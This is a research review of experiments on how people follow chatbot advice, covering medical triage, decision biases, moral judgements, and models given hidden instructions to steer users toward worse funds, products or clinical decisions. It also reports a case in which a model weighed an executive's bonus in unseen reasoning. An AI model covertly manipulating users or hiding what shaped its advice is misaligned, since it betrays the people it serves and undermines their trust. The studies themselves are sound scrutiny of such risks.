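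In each of the five experiments, a control group answered the same questions without the model. In the first, the other participants could send each question to the model live. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so in the later experiments the researchers showed one of three answers stored from the first. In the fifth, the stored answer appeared automatically.

In the last three experiments, a random half of participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the results without and with the model.

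| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer (without → with) | Answered correctly (without → with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, confidence measured (812 people) | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Advice on request, frequent payment reminders (843) | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Advice shown automatically (853) | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
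| | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Without money at stake, people with the model got 9.2% of questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with the model were also much surer of themselves, with an average rating of 76 out of 100 compared with 30. The group with the model answered more questions and still got fewer right, so some people must have given up answers that they would otherwise have got right.

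People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. When advice was optional, they asked for it on about 4.5 to 5 of the six questions, compared with more than 5 without money at stake. They also got more answers right, but they still answered far too often. Under this payment rule, answering makes money on average only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. In the first of these experiments, people with the model got 17% of the questions right and 81% wrong, and lost an average of about 38 cents over six questions. People without it also guessed too readily and lost about 7 cents, while leaving every question blank would have cost nothing.

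### How far the film questions generalise

People could have been sensible to rely on the model even though its advice was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the wrong advice rules out sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but whether it is sensible to rely on an adviser depends on what a person could know beforehand. The participants presumably didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on films has good reason to trust one about a film, and the same confidence might have been justified on ordinary trivia.

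Stronger models did much better on the same questions. In July 2026 the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which all got the question about Monica's car wrong but often answered the others correctly. All three correctly identified Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams* as a cat. People who relied on one of these models as heavily as the participants relied on Step 3.5 Flash would probably have scored far higher than people without a model. The threefold drop in accuracy therefore results from how the researchers chose the questions, and doesn't show how chatbots affect people's accuracy in general.

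The finding that people seldom notice a plausible false answer when they know little about the subject probably does carry over. But the researchers gave no group correct advice, so the experiments can't show whether people would have followed true answers more readily than false ones. Marcoccia and colleagues also summarise experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied whether an AI's answers were accurate. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and paying them for accuracy reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

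At least one stored answer, that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green, was correct according to the researchers' answer key. Some of the few correct answers in the groups with the model may therefore have come from people following its advice.

### Can readers judge a medical answer?

People who ask about a symptom often get a plausible answer but know too little to check it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer them. Four doctors rated the accuracy of the model's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. About 300 people took part in three experiments, each reading ten answers that included doctors' answers and both accurate and inaccurate answers from the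 model.

In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for the model's accurate answers and 50% for its inaccurate ones, about the same as chance. They were equally confident when right and when wrong.

Failing to recognise the author does no harm if readers can recognise a bad answer, but participants in the second experiment rarely did. Without knowing the source, they judged 87% of the model's inaccurate answers valid, compared with 95% of its accurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They also rated how likely they would be to follow the advice if they were the patient. On a five-point scale, the averages were 3.85 for the model's inaccurate answers, 4.00 for its accurate ones and 3.68 for the doctors' answers, with no significant differences. Participants may have had a slight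 sense of which answers were better, but it would have protected few of them from bad advice.

Some of the answers in the low-accuracy group may have been reasonable, and readers who accepted them may have been right. Each doctor could rate an answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate. An answer that one doctor rated accurate and three rated maybe accurate counted as low in accuracy, although nobody had rated it inaccurate. The doctors also knew that a model had written the answers, which may have lowered their ratings. When doctors knew the source, they rated the model's answers as less accurate than other doctors' answers, but a separate group who didn't know the source found no significant difference.

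The comparison with doctors has another weakness. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out that doctors tend to post on the forum voluntarily, so their answers may not have been their best. Some were hard to follow, and participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the model's. The study is stronger evidence that lay readers struggle to tell good answers from bad than that they would follow a model over their own doctor.

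A test of a newer model, ChatGPT-4.0, provides some support. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, reports that Zada and colleagues gave the model open-ended questions with incomplete information, like those people ask when trying to diagnose themselves. Experts and non-experts agreed on whether the answer was correct for only 34% of the answers.

### Influence that people do not notice

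People who don't realise that advice has influenced them have little reason to check it. An early experiment, described in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), suggested that people often don't notice the influence. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers on each side.

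They then recruited 1,851 Americans and showed each person one of these answers and one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. In both versions, people who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it than people who read an argument against it. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority view. Telling people that the argument came from ChatGPT made little difference.

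Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. This figure alone doesn't show that they were mistaken, because the advice may have changed the judgements of only the other 20%.

Better evidence comes from what people said they would have thought without the advice. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so if people could discount its influence, their answers would have been similar whichever side it took. Instead, the answers differed according to the advice, in most cases by about as much as the actual judgements did. Many people had apparently adopted the chatbot's position and believed they would have held it anyway. Landes and colleagues' participants were similarly unaware of the influence of the advice they read about the uncle and the laptop.

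The main weakness is that the analysis covers only 767 people, 41% of those recruited. Krügel and colleagues excluded everyone who could not afterwards identify both the adviser and the side it had taken, as they had planned to do. People who remember advice may be those it influenced most, so the effect on an average reader could be smaller.

Such advice doesn't work on every decision. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two further studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice had effects similar to an expert's, including on some decisions unrelated to morality. But advice to take a smaller, immediate reward had no effect, and decisions based on negative emotions were harder to shift. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced, though this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI.

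### Correct medical knowledge that did not help users

An adviser that is wrong can mislead people, and even a knowledgeable one may not help them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults everyday medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. One group of doctors had agreed on the correct action for each scenario, and another had listed the relevant conditions.

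The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, often the National Health Service's.

The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full text of a scenario. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which implies a rate of a little under half.

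The transcripts show where the information got lost:

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model receives the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model mentions it while talking to a user | about 69% |
| User names it in the final answer | under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred partly because users left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that users gave incomplete information at the start of 16, and mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the symptoms of gallstones, for example, didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details a doctor would have asked for.

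The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. In another, the model recommended that a user in Britain call part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

It isn't always clear whether the model or the user is at fault for bad advice. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are symptoms of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the person sent to emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. The model should still have been more cautious with the other user, or asked how the headache began.

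The bigger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, when users had to choose among its suggestions. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Users named 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 39% were correct. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have been right about 34% of the time, so users did hardly better than chance.

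#### What to do about the symptoms

The 95% and 34.5% figures are for naming a condition, but patients most need to know whether to seek care and how urgently. The models did much worse on this question, choosing the correct action 56.3% of the time when given the full scenario. Even a user who passed on every detail and always followed the model's advice would therefore have been wrong more than four times in ten. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between the control group and the users of any model.

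People's opinions of the models did not reliably reflect how much the models had helped them. Participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they chose the right action no more often and identified fewer conditions.

#### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. They would probably choose the right course of action more often if given the full scenario. Whether their users would also do better depends partly on whether the models ask for missing information. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that training doesn't encourage asking, because it rewards models for continuing text and giving answers that people like, not for noticing a symptom that nobody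 has mentioned. This plausibly explains the older models' behaviour, but developers could train models to ask more questions.

Tests of newer models often use patients simulated by language models. *ELICITED* (2026), for example, uses them to test how well models draw out a patient's symptoms and history. Such tests are cheap and can show which questions a model asks, but they may not predict what happens with people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the simulations named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. Their choices were also unrealistically uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated participants chose the right action or none did.

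A trial registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, adds a useful step to the British design. Its 6,360 participants make a first guess without help before they use a model or a search engine. Researchers can then distinguish people who corrected a wrong guess after using the model from people who abandoned a right one, which Bean and colleagues couldn't do.

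### Help with common errors of judgement

People may benefit more when the model can see the whole problem. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies psychology to public policy, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 British and American adults. The participants in BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) faced four situations in which people commonly make mistakes:

- **Sunk cost.** A club has paid for a hotel meeting room and can't get the money back. A library then offers a better room for free. What the club has already spent shouldn't matter, but people are more likely to keep the hotel if it was £300 than if it was £30.
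- **Outcome bias.** A taxi driver takes the route that makes fewer drivers late, but gets stuck and the passenger misses a flight. Many people then switch to the worse route next time.
- **Anchoring.** People estimate how many babies are born in the US each day, after seeing a random number that is either far too low or far too high.
- **Decoy.** A magazine offers an online subscription, and a dearer one that adds the print edition. Some people also see a third option that nobody should want, print alone for the same price as both together. It can make the dearer bundle look like a bargain.

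The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One had no model, one could click to chat with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but to a version instructed to ask questions that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers. The table compares the size of each error in the group with no model and the group that had to consult the ordinary version.

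| Error | What the figure measures | No model | Had to consult the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Extra share keeping the hotel after paying more | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Extra share choosing the worse route after bad luck | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Gap between median estimates after high and low numbers | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |
| Decoy | Fall in share choosing the online subscription | 10 points | 30 points |

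The model substantially reduced three of the errors. In the hotel scenario, the free library room was better regardless of what the club had already paid for the hotel. BIT's regression results imply that about half of the people without a model still kept the hotel after paying £300, compared with about a third of those who consulted it. The anchoring result is weaker evidence about judgement, because people have little need to guess the number of births when a model gives them roughly the right figure, which is about 9,900 a day.

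The decoy scenario went wrong because the model's advice was inconsistent. When there were only two options, the model could warn that the more expensive one was there to influence the buyer, steering people towards the cheaper one. With the decoy present, it could correctly explain the trick but still recommend the option the decoy was meant to sell. People followed the advice in both cases, so the model tripled the decoy's effect.

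Encouraging reflection was less effective than giving answers. The reflective version did not significantly reduce the sunk-cost error, and people who used it showed more outcome bias than those who got ordinary advice. But it made people's answers to two versions of the trolley problem more consistent, perhaps because its questions drew attention to what the versions had in common.

Participants in the experiment said what they would do, without having to book a room or drive to an airport. BIT warns that people don't always do what they say they would, and treats stated intentions as a likely upper limit on real behaviour. The reduction in errors with the model could therefore be smaller in practice, but it may not be if people with and without the model overstate equally how sensibly they would act.

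Uneven dropout is a more serious problem. Among people without a model, 94% finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the ordinary version and 65% of those who had to consult the reflective one. The people who left may have been more impatient or less interested in advice. BIT calculated that some of the effects could shrink substantially or even reverse if those people differed from the others in the worst possible way. That extreme case is unlikely, but the benefit for people unwilling to make the effort to talk to a chatbot is unknown.

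The improvement also disappeared when participants later faced new sunk-cost and decoy scenarios without the model. Those who had used it earlier made the same errors as everyone else. In a four-week study of 67 people, a chatbot made participants 21% more accurate at detecting fake news while they could use it, but they became worse at spotting misinformation on their own, according to MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*.

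### When an accurate adviser makes for accurate decisions

Advice improves accuracy when it corrects a mistake and reduces it when it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Let *p* be the probability that a person would be right alone and *q* the probability that the advice is right. If the person adopts right advice with probability *a* and wrong advice with probability *b*, the average change in their accuracy is

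$$q \times a \times (1-p) - (1-q) \times b \times p$$

This assumes that the advice is equally likely to be right whether the person is right or wrong. If people can't tell good advice from bad, *a* and *b* are equal and the formula reduces to *a*(*q* − *p*). The advice then helps when the adviser is right more often than the person, and the more readily people follow it, the more they gain.

For the film questions, people's accuracy without advice, *p*, was 27.5% when nothing was at stake. With advice it fell to 9.2%, so they must have adopted about two-thirds of the advice even if all of it was wrong. That is far more than the usual weight of about a third in the judge-advisor system, perhaps because they saw the advice before answering. But on these assumptions, a model that was right more than 27.5% of the time would have made the same people more accurate.

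The formula also helps explain why the models made no visible difference to whether people sought the right medical care. With *p* at 43% and *q* at 56.3%, people who followed a third of the advice would gain only about 4 percentage points. A comparison of two groups of 600 answers can't reliably detect a difference below about 6 points. And *q* was probably lower in the actual conversations, where the models often lacked information about important symptoms.

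If readers could tell good advice from bad, *b* would be smaller than *a*, but the medical answers suggest that lay readers have little ability to do so. Suppose readers acted on every answer they judged valid, which would make *a* 95% and *b* 87%. Suppose also that 56% of the answers were accurate, as Shekar and colleagues found for GPT-3. The advice would then help anyone who would be right less than 58% of the time without it. If readers couldn't tell good answers from bad at all, the threshold would be 56%, so their judgement would raise it by only two percentage points.

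People who can't judge the advice depend on its accuracy in the conversation they actually have, which can be much lower than in a test where the model gets all the facts. BIT avoided one cause of this gap, missing information, by putting the whole scenario into the model's instructions, so a participant could type "please help with this question" without leaving anything out. Bean and colleagues' participants had to decide for themselves which symptoms to mention. Software that drafts a recommendation from a case file also avoids this problem if the file is complete, but the person who reads the recommendation still has to recognise when it is wrong.

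## What happens when the model is told to serve someone else's interest?

Nobody had told the models in the film and medical experiments to mislead anyone. But a chatbot's operator can give the model written instructions that users never see, and these may favour whatever earns the operator the most money. This is a conflict of interest, like that of a bank employee who earns a commission on one of the funds she recommends. Bank customers can at least guess that the employee has sales targets. A chatbot's advice can be equally fluent and polite whatever its instructions are, so users can infer little about those instructions from the text.

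When Claude raised money for Save the Children, its hidden goal served a good cause. Other experiments have tested whether a model can persuade people to make choices that are worse for them.

### Steering people towards a worse option

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss everyday decisions with GPT-4o. Each person worked through three scenarios, either financial (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as a conflict with a close friend), which gave 699 observations. Every scenario described a fictional user's situation and four options, one designed to be the best and three designed to be harmful in some way. The harmful financial options included a product over the user's budget and one with a low price but a costly subscription.

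Participants rated the options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three advisers, all of which had the participant's personality profile:

- **Neutral.** The model was to give unbiased help.
- **Hidden goal.** The model was to steer the user towards one of the worse options. Its instructions promised it 100 points for success, 50 if the user chose another bad option and none for the best one.
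- **Hidden goal with tactics.** The model had the same goal and a list of established psychological influence tactics.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the hidden goal shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. The journal *PNAS* published the results in September 2026.

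It also multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) misreported this as people choosing badly five to eight times more often. If 25% of people would prefer a worse option anyway, the odds are 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by five gives 5 to 3, or 62.5%, which is only two and a half times as many people.

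Most participants still called the advisers with a hidden goal helpful:

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called it helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called it helpful, emotional | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned a possible hidden motive, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned a possible hidden motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

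The researchers did not ask about hidden motives, so more people may have been suspicious than said so. Even so, a user who uses only one adviser cannot make the comparison in the table, and most users would have reported that the biased adviser helped.

The added tactics did not reliably increase the effect. The experiment had only about 39 people for each combination of adviser and type of scenario, so it could have missed a moderate increase. But telling the model which option to favour was enough to produce an effect, so a company wouldn't need expertise in manipulation. The tactics may have been counterproductive in the financial scenarios, where more people became suspicious.

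The main weakness is that the choices were hypothetical, so participants had little reason to resist a sales pitch. The researchers also decided which option was best, and the best option is harder to judge for a quarrel with a friend than for a purchase with a fixed budget.

### Two funds, one of which always pays more

The index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues avoids both problems, because participants kept what their investments earned and one choice was always worse. Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 were investors and the rest played banks or financial advisers.

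Investors received 100 units of play money in each of six periods and decided how much of it to put into an index fund. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. One took 2 units from every purchase and 9% of the final value. The other took 6 units from every purchase but only 3% of the final value. An investor who put in *x* units each period would end up with

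$$\text{final value} = (x - \text{purchase fee}) \times (1 - \text{final fee}) \times \text{growth}$$

Growth was the same for both funds, so it could not affect which one was better. Leaving growth out, an investment of 100 units comes to 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 in the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 in the second. For an investment of 45 units, the first fund is better, with 39.1 against 37.8. The second fund becomes better above about 67 units.

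The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini. When the researchers asked it neutrally which fund was better, it was right in 99% of 1,000 tests. In the experiment, they told it to promote one fund, chosen at random. Each fund was cheaper on one of the two fees, so the chatbot could truthfully argue for either by stressing the fee on which that fund was cheaper.

Without advice, 64% of investors picked the better fund. The table shows how many did so with each kind of adviser:

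| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Lay person on commission, disclosed | 80% | 49% |
| Financial professional on commission, disclosed | 82% | 38% |

A biased chatbot can therefore be better than none if its owner's interests usually match the customer's. By these figures, investors would do better with the first chatbot than without advice if it promoted the right fund more than about 55% of the time. In the experiment it promoted the right fund half the time, so its good and bad effects roughly cancelled out.

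Being good at the task did little to protect investors from bad advice. Among those who put in at least 67 units, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only 48% did when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Those who invested less chose correctly only 28% of the time without advice, perhaps because they looked for the lower percentage fee. They gained the most from a chatbot that promoted the better fund.

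Participants were paid according to their choices, but the stakes were tiny. At the index's expected growth, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested everything about 6 pence, and it cost nobody more than about 9 pence. The experiment is good evidence that people often fail to spot bad advice about fees, but weaker evidence that they would follow it without checking if they were investing their life savings. Over decades, though, small differences in fees can add up to large losses.

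### Does it help to disclose the interest?

The bank's chatbot influenced people about as much as the one with no disclosed interest. When both promoted the worse fund, the share of correct choices differed by less than one percentage point, with a 95% interval from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher for the bank's chatbot. Disclosure might have helped a few people choose correctly, but most of the chatbot's influence remained.

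However, the disclosure was vague. Investors learned that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on the investors' choice, but not how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. The researchers also introduced the bank and disclosed its interest at the same time. If some investors trusted a bank's chatbot more than an anonymous one, that extra trust could have hidden an effect of the disclosure.

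*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a more specific disclosure. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books in a real catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from it. Some participants used a search engine and others a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One group got a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.

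The last column of the table is a detection score, the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
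| Chatbot told to persuade, with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The label and warning lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The reported standard errors are consistent with a reduction of up to about 12 points, which would still leave the share far above the 26.8% for a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. Telling the model to be subtle reduced its influence much more than the label and warning did, but also made that influence harder to notice.

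Salvi and colleagues measured whether the chatbot steered people's choices, not whether it harmed them. They chose the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the others. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books had been sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with 1 point in the search group. But only about a third had kept their book in the first place, so most people valued it at less than a dollar and had little reason to resist being steered.

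#### Human advisers with something to sell

Human advisers also give conflicted advice outside the laboratory. Greubel and colleagues cite research in which insurance agents working for commission recommended products that were strictly worse than the alternatives. In their own experiment, the professionals steered investors to the worse fund almost as effectively as the chatbot did, though only about 100 investors dealt with a professional promoting each fund. Because the experiment disclosed every human adviser's commission, it can't show whether disclosure works better for human advisers than for chatbots.

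Older research suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. Those who had to disclose this gave higher figures than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount the figures enough to offset the difference. Similarly, if a warning label on a chatbot reduced sales, a company could respond by making the chatbot's instructions more aggressive.

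#### Expertise

Knowing a subject well may not protect people from slanted advice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, each analyst's AI agent was randomly assigned to favour one of two options. Analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, but both options were defensible. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), tested physicians on cases with harmful options. Physicians made harmful decisions 49% of the time when the model was secretly told to steer them towards those options, compared with 2% when it steered them towards correct ones. Most of the physicians it misled reported nothing unusual about it.

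### Advertising in chatbots

Salvi and colleagues note that companies now experimenting with chat advertising had earlier described it as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". It has since become a large business. In May 2025, Google extended advertising to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). OpenAI followed with ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By the end of August these were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, which OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) presents as a way to help fund the free version. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gave totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. The company tells advertisers they can reach people as they "explore, compare and decide what to buy", which is when people are likely to ask for advice.

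OpenAI says that it selects ads separately from the system that writes ChatGPT's replies, but the conversation still determines which ads appear. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the ad system turns the conversation into search queries, and that a language model interprets the chat and nominates possible ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that the ad system interprets what the user wants across several messages and runs auctions. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduces a more visual format and new ways to build confidence that the company is keeping to its advertising principles.

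If the answers really are independent of the ads, the book experiment suggests that the ads will influence people far less than a chatbot told to sell would, since just putting sponsored books first had little effect. But the separation that EconoTimes describes is an engineering choice, which also stops a slow ad service from delaying replies. Users can't check whether commercial interests affect the answers in some other way.

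OpenAI's arrangement for ChatGPT also doesn't govern the instructions that a shop or travel site writes for its own assistant. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on such conflicts of interest. When their instructions gently favoured a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much, most of the 23 recommended it, according to *Just Ask for a Table*, which repeated the study on 12 models.

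Users may be able to protect themselves to some extent. The best user request that *Just Ask for a Table* tested cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero on two OpenAI models. As the title indicates, asking for a table can be enough, perhaps because it puts the prices side by side. But the tests had no human participants, and the models' instructions only nudged them toward sponsored options. A company could instead tell its assistant to leave cheaper flights out of the table.

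### Slanted advice without instructions to slant it

A model may also favour somebody else's interest when nobody has told it to. Mireshghallah (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 AI agents access to personal information, such as emails, and asked them to choose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight of them systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users than for less wealthy users who made the same request. This could sometimes be reasonable, since a wealthy traveller may gladly pay for a shorter flight. But some agents still took wealth into account when the user had asked for the cheapest option, which is much harder to defend.

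In a workplace, the conflict may be between an executive and the company. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a test in which a chief executive's bonus depended on operating income reaching $9.8 million, and the forecast was $30,000 short. Ending a research programme would save $75,000, enough to reach the target. One model worked this out in its reasoning, which the recipient would not see, and recommended ending the programme because of execution risk, missing expertise and pressure on margins. These reasons could all be sound, and a single case can't show that the bonus determined the recommendation. But someone reading only the recommendation would not learn that the model had considered the bonus.

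The researchers who ran these experiments disagree somewhat about the remedy. According to The Standard, Sabour's team wants more transparency and stronger governance. In a statement from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg, one of the index-fund researchers, argues that transparency about the use of AI is not enough and that providers should have to monitor and audit their systems. The experiments on disclosure support Herweg's view. But an audit would need access to the model's instructions, because GPT-5 mini passed the neutral test 99% of the time and still led most investors to the worse fund when told to promote it.

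## Does the influence last, and does it make people decide alike?

Most experiments so far measured people's choices within minutes of the advice, so they can't show whether its influence fades within hours or lasts for years. Whether people who ask the same few models end up deciding alike is a separate question. Advice that differs from user to user could change people permanently without making them more similar, and advice that pushes everyone the same way could wear off within minutes.

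### Values that shifted for a few minutes

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a model changes people's priorities without recommending anything. In the study, 200 American adults read three dilemmas that real people had posted online and wrote advice on each. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where they and their partner liked living.

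Before advising on the second dilemma, three-quarters of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" by raising points to consider without recommending an action or arguing for any value. The other participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Nobody used a model for the first or third dilemma.

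After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in a third of a standard values questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how much they resembled the people in short descriptions. In a preliminary study of 100 people, the three parts had given similar results. The main score was the average rating for seven items about personal interests, such as achievement and independence, minus the average for ten items about social interests, such as tradition and care for others.

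Right after the conversation, this score had risen by 0.43 points more among people who talked to ChatGPT than among those who only read. The difference was 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. These differences arose mainly because people rated success and status as more important, while their ratings of concern for others barely fell. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

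The effect may not have vanished. About a third of the narrowing came from the reading group, whose scores kept rising. The reported precision implies a 95% interval of about 0.26 either side of each estimate, so half of the original shift could have remained. The third dilemma was also new, and thinking about a different problem may have reset people's priorities more than the six-minute delay did.

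Rahman and colleagues did not score which option participants recommended, so it is unknown whether the shift in values changed participants' advice. If it did, the shift would still be a concern despite being brief, because people often consult a chatbot just before they decide.

### Moral judgements two weeks later

Two other experiments found longer-lasting effects, but with models instructed to push a particular view. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas three times. In the second round, they discussed each dilemma with a version of GPT-4o that reasoned either from moral rules or from consequences. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how far their judgements followed rules, and by 0.98 in how far they followed consequences.

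Two weeks later, when participants judged the dilemmas again without a model, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Between a quarter and two-fifths of the original difference had disappeared, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed some cases with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and others with a neutral one. Among the cases discussed with the persuasive chatbot, the average rating for those participants had first judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the cases discussed with the neutral chatbot did not detectably change.

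The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer twice, so the ratings might have shifted without the chatbot. The neutral cases are a weak check on this because their average started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the change between the last two ratings was not significant.

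Both experiments asked people about the same cases again, so participants may have remembered their verdicts. Effects on new decisions seem to fade more. The Behavioural Insights Team's participants made the usual errors again when they faced new scenarios without a model. People Claude had persuaded to donate gave no more than others when they received a new bonus months later. A model may well have a more lasting effect on someone's opinion of a particular case than on how they decide in general. A proper test would bring people back after two weeks to judge both old and new dilemmas.

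### Scientists who rate the same idea differently

People also change their answers when nobody has tried to influence them. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) measured how much. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in their own field in each of two sessions, typically about three weeks apart. A language model had written six of the ideas in each session. The seventh came from a recent paper and was the same both times, but participants didn't know it would reappear. Participants scored each idea's overall quality from 0 to 10 and rated eight features, such as originality and clarity.

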